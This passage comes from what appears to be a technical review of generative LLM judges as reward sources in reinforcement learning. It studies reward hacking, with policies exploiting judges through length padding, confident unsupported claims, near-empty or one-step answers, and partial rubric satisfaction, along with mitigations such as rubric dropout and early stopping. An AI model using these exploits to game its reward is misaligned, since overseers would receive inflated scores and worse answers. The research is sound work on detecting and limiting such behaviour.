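| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
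| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and the interval for its advantage was entirely above zero in five. Its average advantage was 126 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In one run, the judge's rating of the policy kept rising while the reference evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 501, a sign of over-optimisation.

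Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the more accurate final version.

Larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1488, 1549 and 1719 when trained with answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. With reasoning judges, however, the same policy did slightly better with the 8-billion-parameter judge (1507) than with the 14-billion-parameter one (1451). Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. In that formula, doubling the size of an answer-only judge adds about 136 points, and doubling the size of the policy adds about 176. The formula has six coefficients fitted to only 16 results, so it may not hold for other model sizes.

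Differences in spread don't directly explain the reversal, because DPO uses only how the judge ranks the two stories. Raychev and colleagues note that equally accurate judges can still affect training differently. Reversing the verdict on a pair changes the gradient of the DPO loss by β × ∇Δ, where ∇Δ measures how the policy's relative preference for one story changes with its weights. Mistakes on pairs with a large ∇Δ therefore harm training more, but accuracy counts every mistake equally. Training also skipped different pairs depending on the judge. Raychev and colleagues did not measure how much either effect contributed.

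### How firm is the result?

The difference may not be due to reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The reasoning judges' GRPO reward included a bonus for being right in both orders, but it had almost no effect because it multiplied every correct reward in a group by the same number, a factor that GRPO's normalisation removed. A reasoning judge that is also rewarded for its reasons might do better.

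The reference evaluator may also favour the answer-only judges, because it is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share their preferences when the policy writes stories unlike those on Reddit. To test this, Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare the best outputs from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, interval 41.7% to 63.1%).

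The answer-only policy won 17 of 40 comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. The reference evaluator's ratings imply about 27 and 33 wins. This small test is inconclusive because the second judge is another answer-only Qwen3 model, it gave only one verdict per pair, and no people rated the stories.

Stories could be rated highly and still be repetitive. When policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. An evaluator that compares two stories at a time cannot detect an opening repeated across hundreds of others.

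The intervals in the table also understate the uncertainty. Each result comes from a single training run, and Raychev and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the recorded comparisons, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The study covers only creative writing and online DPO, so the ranking could differ for mathematics or GRPO.

### Where reasoning judges did better

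Two results in the same study favour reasoning judges. The smallest policy reached 1048 with a reasoning judge and 1013 with an answer-only one, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Without special training, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge also produced a higher peak than its answer-only counterpart, 542 against 476. Answer-only judging did better only after both kinds of judge had been trained. In the *RRC* experiments described earlier, which used GRPO, judges with and without a rationale trained about equally good policies.

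In Wang and colleagues' experiment with rationale rewards, higher accuracy went with a better policy. Both judges reasoned, but the one that was also rewarded for its reasons was more accurate, and the policy it trained scored about seven points higher on creative writing.

This seems to conflict with the checkpoint result, where a more accurate reasoning judge trained a worse policy. The shortcut problem described earlier might explain the conflict. A judge rewarded only for its verdicts may become more accurate on the fixed pairs in ways that fail once the policy's outputs change. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

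### What to measure before choosing a judge

A judge's accuracy on the kind of prompt the system will receive is a reasonable guide to how well it will work for Best-of-N. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a category of prompts generally predicted Best-of-N results in that category, but not PPO results.

A judge that will supply training reward should be tested on responses from the policy it will train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on dataset responses but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Wen and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses, but their reward models differed only in how many training labels were flipped, and flipping labels probably made the models worse on all kinds of response. The test should also report accuracy for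 each category separately, since an average can hide a weakness that the policy learns to exploit.

The spread of the rewards is easy to check because the check needs no labels. A developer can judge a few hundred groups of responses and count the groups in which every reward is the same. Suppose a judge answers only "Yes" or "No" and approves 95% of responses, independently of one another. All eight responses in a group then get the same verdict 66% of the time, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. With a 50% approval rate, this happens less than 1% of the time. The check needs repeating during training because the approval rate rises as the policy improves.

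A judge's base model also affects how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF can work significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so the top judge on a leaderboard may be the wrong choice for a particular policy.

A short training run with each of the two or three best candidate judges is still the most informative test, and one candidate can be an earlier checkpoint of the same judge. The other training settings should stay fixed, because changing them can easily hide a difference between judges. When Raychev and colleagues kept the same judge but lowered DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak rose from 357 to 1122.

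The ratings should come from people if possible, or otherwise from an evaluator whose base model and training data differ from the judge's. They should cover several points in the training run. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, so a single rating at the end would have missed both peaks. Someone should also read a few dozen outputs in a row, which would quickly reveal any opening line they share.

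## How does training exploit a generative judge, and what limits the damage?

The creative-writing policies that Raychev and colleagues trained reached a peak and then got worse, although their judges stayed the same. Researchers had already measured this pattern with scalar reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

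R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and α and β depend on the small reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and is back to zero when d reaches 12.

The decline happens because every judge overrates some responses, and training reinforces those too. Real improvements are easy to find early in training, but as they get harder to find, the overrated responses become the easiest source of extra reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the judge as a lossy compression of what people want, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

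### Two scores that separate

Generative judges that grade with rubrics produce the same curves. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose for about 240 steps. Sonnet's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

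The warning sign is that one judge's curve rises while the other's falls, not simply that there is a gap between them. If GPT-4o mini were always 30 points too generous, its curve would run parallel to Sonnet's. The curves could still move in opposite directions if an evaluator's own errors changed as the policy changed, so Yang and colleagues also checked the policy's outputs and found that they had become repetitive and template-like.

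### Which biases can a policy use?

A judge's preference for the first or second response is the hardest bias for a policy to exploit, because the policy cannot choose where its response appears. If the new response always comes first, every response in a GRPO group benefits equally, and subtracting the group's average removes much of the effect. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, found that GPT-4 chose the same winner in both orders only 65% of the time and mostly favoured the first response when it did not. This bias still does harm because it turns close comparisons into noise, which probably leaves cruder features such as length to decide the reward.

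Length is much easier to exploit. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics, changing only the judge between runs.

| Training judge | Average length in characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
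| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% |

A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, and few rubrics deduct points for padding. If the longest answers in a group tend to score best, training makes the next group a little longer, and answers keep growing. A length penalty stopped this growth almost completely. It also raised the policy's HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.314, but the test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so some of the gain may come from fewer answers being cut off.

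Training rewards a confident style because a judge without evidence often can't tell whether a confident claim is true. Wang, Tian and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the features that policies learn to produce because those features reliably won approval. The general-purpose judge in the factuality experiments described earlier hardly raised its rating when researchers corrected a factual error, so a policy trained with such a judge loses almost no reward by guessing confidently.

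Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher, although they did not consider the data sufficient to establish a bias. When training compares answers within a group written by one policy, a fixed bonus for the family would cancel out because every answer would receive it. The policy can still increase its reward by moving towards the phrasing that the judge's family uses. An evaluator from the same family would probably reward that phrasing too, making the decline in quality harder to see.

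### Rubrics satisfied without better answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

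With the weak judge, the undeserved share of newly earned credit rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

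Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 mistakes by judges and found that three kinds each made up about a third. Suppose a criterion asks for a dose of 150 mEq and a warning about overcorrection. A judge might accept an answer that gives only the dose, treat the warning as implied, or accept a general remark about careful dosing. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions.

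Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward a worse answer. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric. When the same panel compared the answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

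The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or something unwanted is absent. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would solve the problem.

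### Scorers that reward stopping early

Step-by-step scoring gives training another way to exploit a judge. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compares a scorer trained on human step labels with one trained without any labels. Both use a small classifier to output the probability that each step is correct, so neither is generative. But a generative step checker gives the optimiser the same kind of numbers, so it could have the same weakness.

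Training with the human-labelled scorer collapsed after about 30 iterations, when the policy began writing near-empty answers that the scorer rated highly. With the unlabelled scorer, training collapsed after about 100 iterations, when the policy began stopping after one correct opening step.

The reward formula partly explains this. It takes roughly the lowest step score in the solution, so each further step can only lower the reward. A solution with nine steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.70 earns about 0.70, while a single safe step can earn 0.98.

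Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third scorer by ordinary supervised learning, using labels from the unlabelled scorer. This time the policy put the whole solution into one long step. They conclude that the exploit depends more on the pattern in the labels than on the training method. Two policies specialised in mathematics were also trained to the end against the unlabelled scorer without any sign of exploitation, so whether exploitation occurs also depends on the policy.

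### How long does a policy take to find a weakness?

In most training runs, nobody knows the judge's weaknesses in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a test bed that adds known biases to a judge. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), policies began exploiting six of eight such biases within 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to find biases that were less related to the task. A short trial run can therefore show no exploitation even if the judge has a serious weakness.

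The review also reports that an automated auditor, which could not see the judge, flagged all six exploited runs. Six runs are too few to establish how reliable the auditor is.

### Asking the judge differently

Judging every pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position but doubles the number of judgements. It doesn't correct biases unrelated to position, such as the length shortcut described earlier. Raychev and colleagues had their judges compare every pair in both orders, and the policies still got worse.

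Using several judges helps only if the system does more than average their grades. When Liu and colleagues trained with a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced a policy that scored 0.296 on HealthBench, and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced one that scored 0.338. Averaging the two judges' grades gave 0.307, worse than using DeepSeek alone. Ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed raised the score to 0.347, although this removed only about 5% of the answers. The system replaces the reward of each ignored answer with the average reward of the other answers in its group, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages it.

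They also tried weighting each judge's expected grade by the judge's confidence, 1/(1 + variance), where the variance is that of the grade under the judge's probabilities for 1 to 5. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is evenly split between 1 and 5. The first has a variance of 0, so its weight is 1. The second has an expected grade of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2. The weighted average is 3.83, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

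Combining this weighting with the disagreement rule gave the best HealthBench score, 0.364, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini as the training judges. However, GPT-4o mini also graded the test. On GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice, the gain over the best single judge was only 0.6 percentage points. The method at least doubles the judging cost, and two judges that share a bias will agree when that bias makes them wrong.

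### Training the judge on bad answers

Near-empty answers can fool generative verifiers too, and the policy in Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments fooled one of the trained verifiers this way. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counters this with adversarial negatives, which are bad answers designed to look acceptable to a judge. It adds 20,000 solutions cut off after their first sentence to a verifier's training data, all labeled incorrect. That verifier almost never accepted the near-empty answers that had fooled other models.

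A program can easily produce these examples without human labels, but they protect only against the kinds of bad answer that someone thought to include. An answer that meets half of a compound criterion is much harder to generate and label automatically, and errors on such answers were common in Mahmoud and colleagues' results.

### Rubric dropout

Scoring with the same rubric at every training step gives the policy a fixed target. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, the policy can learn to open every answer with a tidy summary and earn the points each time. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, remove a random part of each rubric at every step. With ten criteria and a dropout rate of 30%, seven randomly chosen criteria count towards the reward at each step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same seven, so their rewards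 remain comparable.

The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

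Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. Scale Labs, which publishes the company's research, described it in September 2026 as a one-line fix with almost no overhead. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, and a program then leaves some of the grades out of the sum.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 without it. On medical questions, the peaks were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly helps when training goes on too long.

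Dropout also works less well when several criteria measure the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear language, a 50% rate removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit, which removes all three half the time. This improved Sonnet's scores further at the same dropout rate, but someone has to group the criteria before training.

### Changing the reward during training

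Dropout varies which criteria count but never adds one, so it can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds written penalties as training continues. In a creative-writing run, the method added a penalty at step 10 for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself. Later penalties targeted stories of well over 2,000 words and endings that repeat the theme for several paragraphs. According to the description of the length penalty, more focused stories in the same group had received lower scores, so the reward model had been rewarding padding.

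Each penalty can arrive only after the fault has appeared, and the policy may already have found another. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that updating the judge adds a further risk, because a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots. In the RLAC experiments described earlier, updating the critic led to biographies with more correct facts, but they relied on an external validator, which most open-ended tasks lack.

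### Limiting how far training goes

Many training setups include a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model by default, but it offers weak protection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it worked much like stopping early. At the same distance from the starting model, a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one trained without it. Gadetsky and colleagues used a small KL penalty in all their runs, including those that collapsed. A stronger penalty can prevent some exploits, as it did with the short, safe answers under factuality rewards, but it also limits real improvement.

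Stopping training at the right time can help more than any of these changes to the reward. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% between steps 400 and 600. Stopping at the peak would have given a score 17 points above that average, whereas dropout raised the average by 7 points. The 17-point figure slightly overstates the benefit of stopping early, because the peak was chosen afterwards and its height is partly due to luck.

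Finding the peak is expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so Yang and colleagues could afford to use it only for periodic checks. The training judge's own score is no substitute, because in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs it was highest at or near the final checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how likely the same policy would be to write them without it:

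Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

If the two averages are −0.80 and −0.50, Δ is −0.30. A value closer to zero means the policy's normal answers have become more like those it writes when it can see the criteria. In the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

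This signal detects a judge's mistakes but not a bad rubric. With the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, yet the resulting medical policy lost to the untrained policy when the panel compared answers without the rubric. A developer also needs occasional evaluations that do not use the training criteria.

### Predicting when exploitation will start

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the problem before an expensive run begins. They define its onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit a loophole. Their simulator gives each training problem three probabilities, for solving it properly, exploiting the loophole and doing anything else. It then samples responses and updates the probabilities at each simulated step:

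new probabilities ∝ a × old probabilities + b.

The term *a* strengthens or weakens what the policy already does on a problem, and *b* adds changes caused by the sampled responses, including responses to other problems. The simulator learns both terms from a few real runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted their predictive model to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, then used it to predict the median onset of exploitation for eight untested setups of a 4-billion-parameter policy. The average error was 11.3%. Estimating the onset from five real runs of each setup gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies a lot between runs. The policy's initial rate of exploitation was a poor predictor of the onset. Sampling more responses per problem made exploitation start earlier, probably because the policy was more likely to find the loophole by chance.

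The simulator can also compare different orders for the training problems. Four orders that the researchers designed and selected with its help delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many alternatives.

So far, the evidence comes only from programming tasks with two known loopholes, where tests supplied the reward and a program could label each exploit. The simulator needs such labels for its reference runs. With a generative judge, developers often don't know what the exploit will be, so they would first have to find it and build a detector. Delaying the exploit also leaves the loophole open and only gives the policy more time to learn before it finds it.

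### Is a generative judge easier to exploit than a scalar head?

A generative judge reasons about the policy's text, so a response can mislead it with claims, formatting or an argument for its own quality. A response can fool a scalar head too, and a scalar head lacks the generative judge's readable rationale and editable criteria, which can help a developer find and close loopholes.

Some results favour generative judges. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace over-optimisation to rewards that cannot distinguish excellent responses from great ones, and report that rubric-based rewards substantially reduce it. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

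Generative checks can also be harder to exploit than simple rules. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. When they added a keyword check for visual evidence to the reward, the smallest model exploited the reward in 27.7% of its responses, up from 25.5%. On ambiguous questions, the rate rose from 30.6% to 36.7%. In a separate chart-reading task, exploitation fell when a vision-language model checked the evidence.

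Yang and colleagues found that the reference score rises and then falls when policies are trained against generative judges, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found with scalar ones. Having the judge reason before its verdict does not remove the problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges instead learnt to write responses that the reference evaluator also overrated, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. Both scores rise together in such a run, so there would be no drop in the reference score to reveal the exploitation.

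Generative judges differ from one another at least as much as these results suggest they differ from scalar reward models. With the same policy and rubrics, the undeserved credit given by GPT-4o mini grew throughout training, while that given by GPT-OSS-120B did not. A fair comparison would build a scalar head and a generative judge from the same base model and data, train identical policies with each, and continue until independent human ratings fell. The *RRC* experiments described earlier come close because they trained both types on the same comparisons, but their results are for each run's best checkpoint and so leave out the decline.
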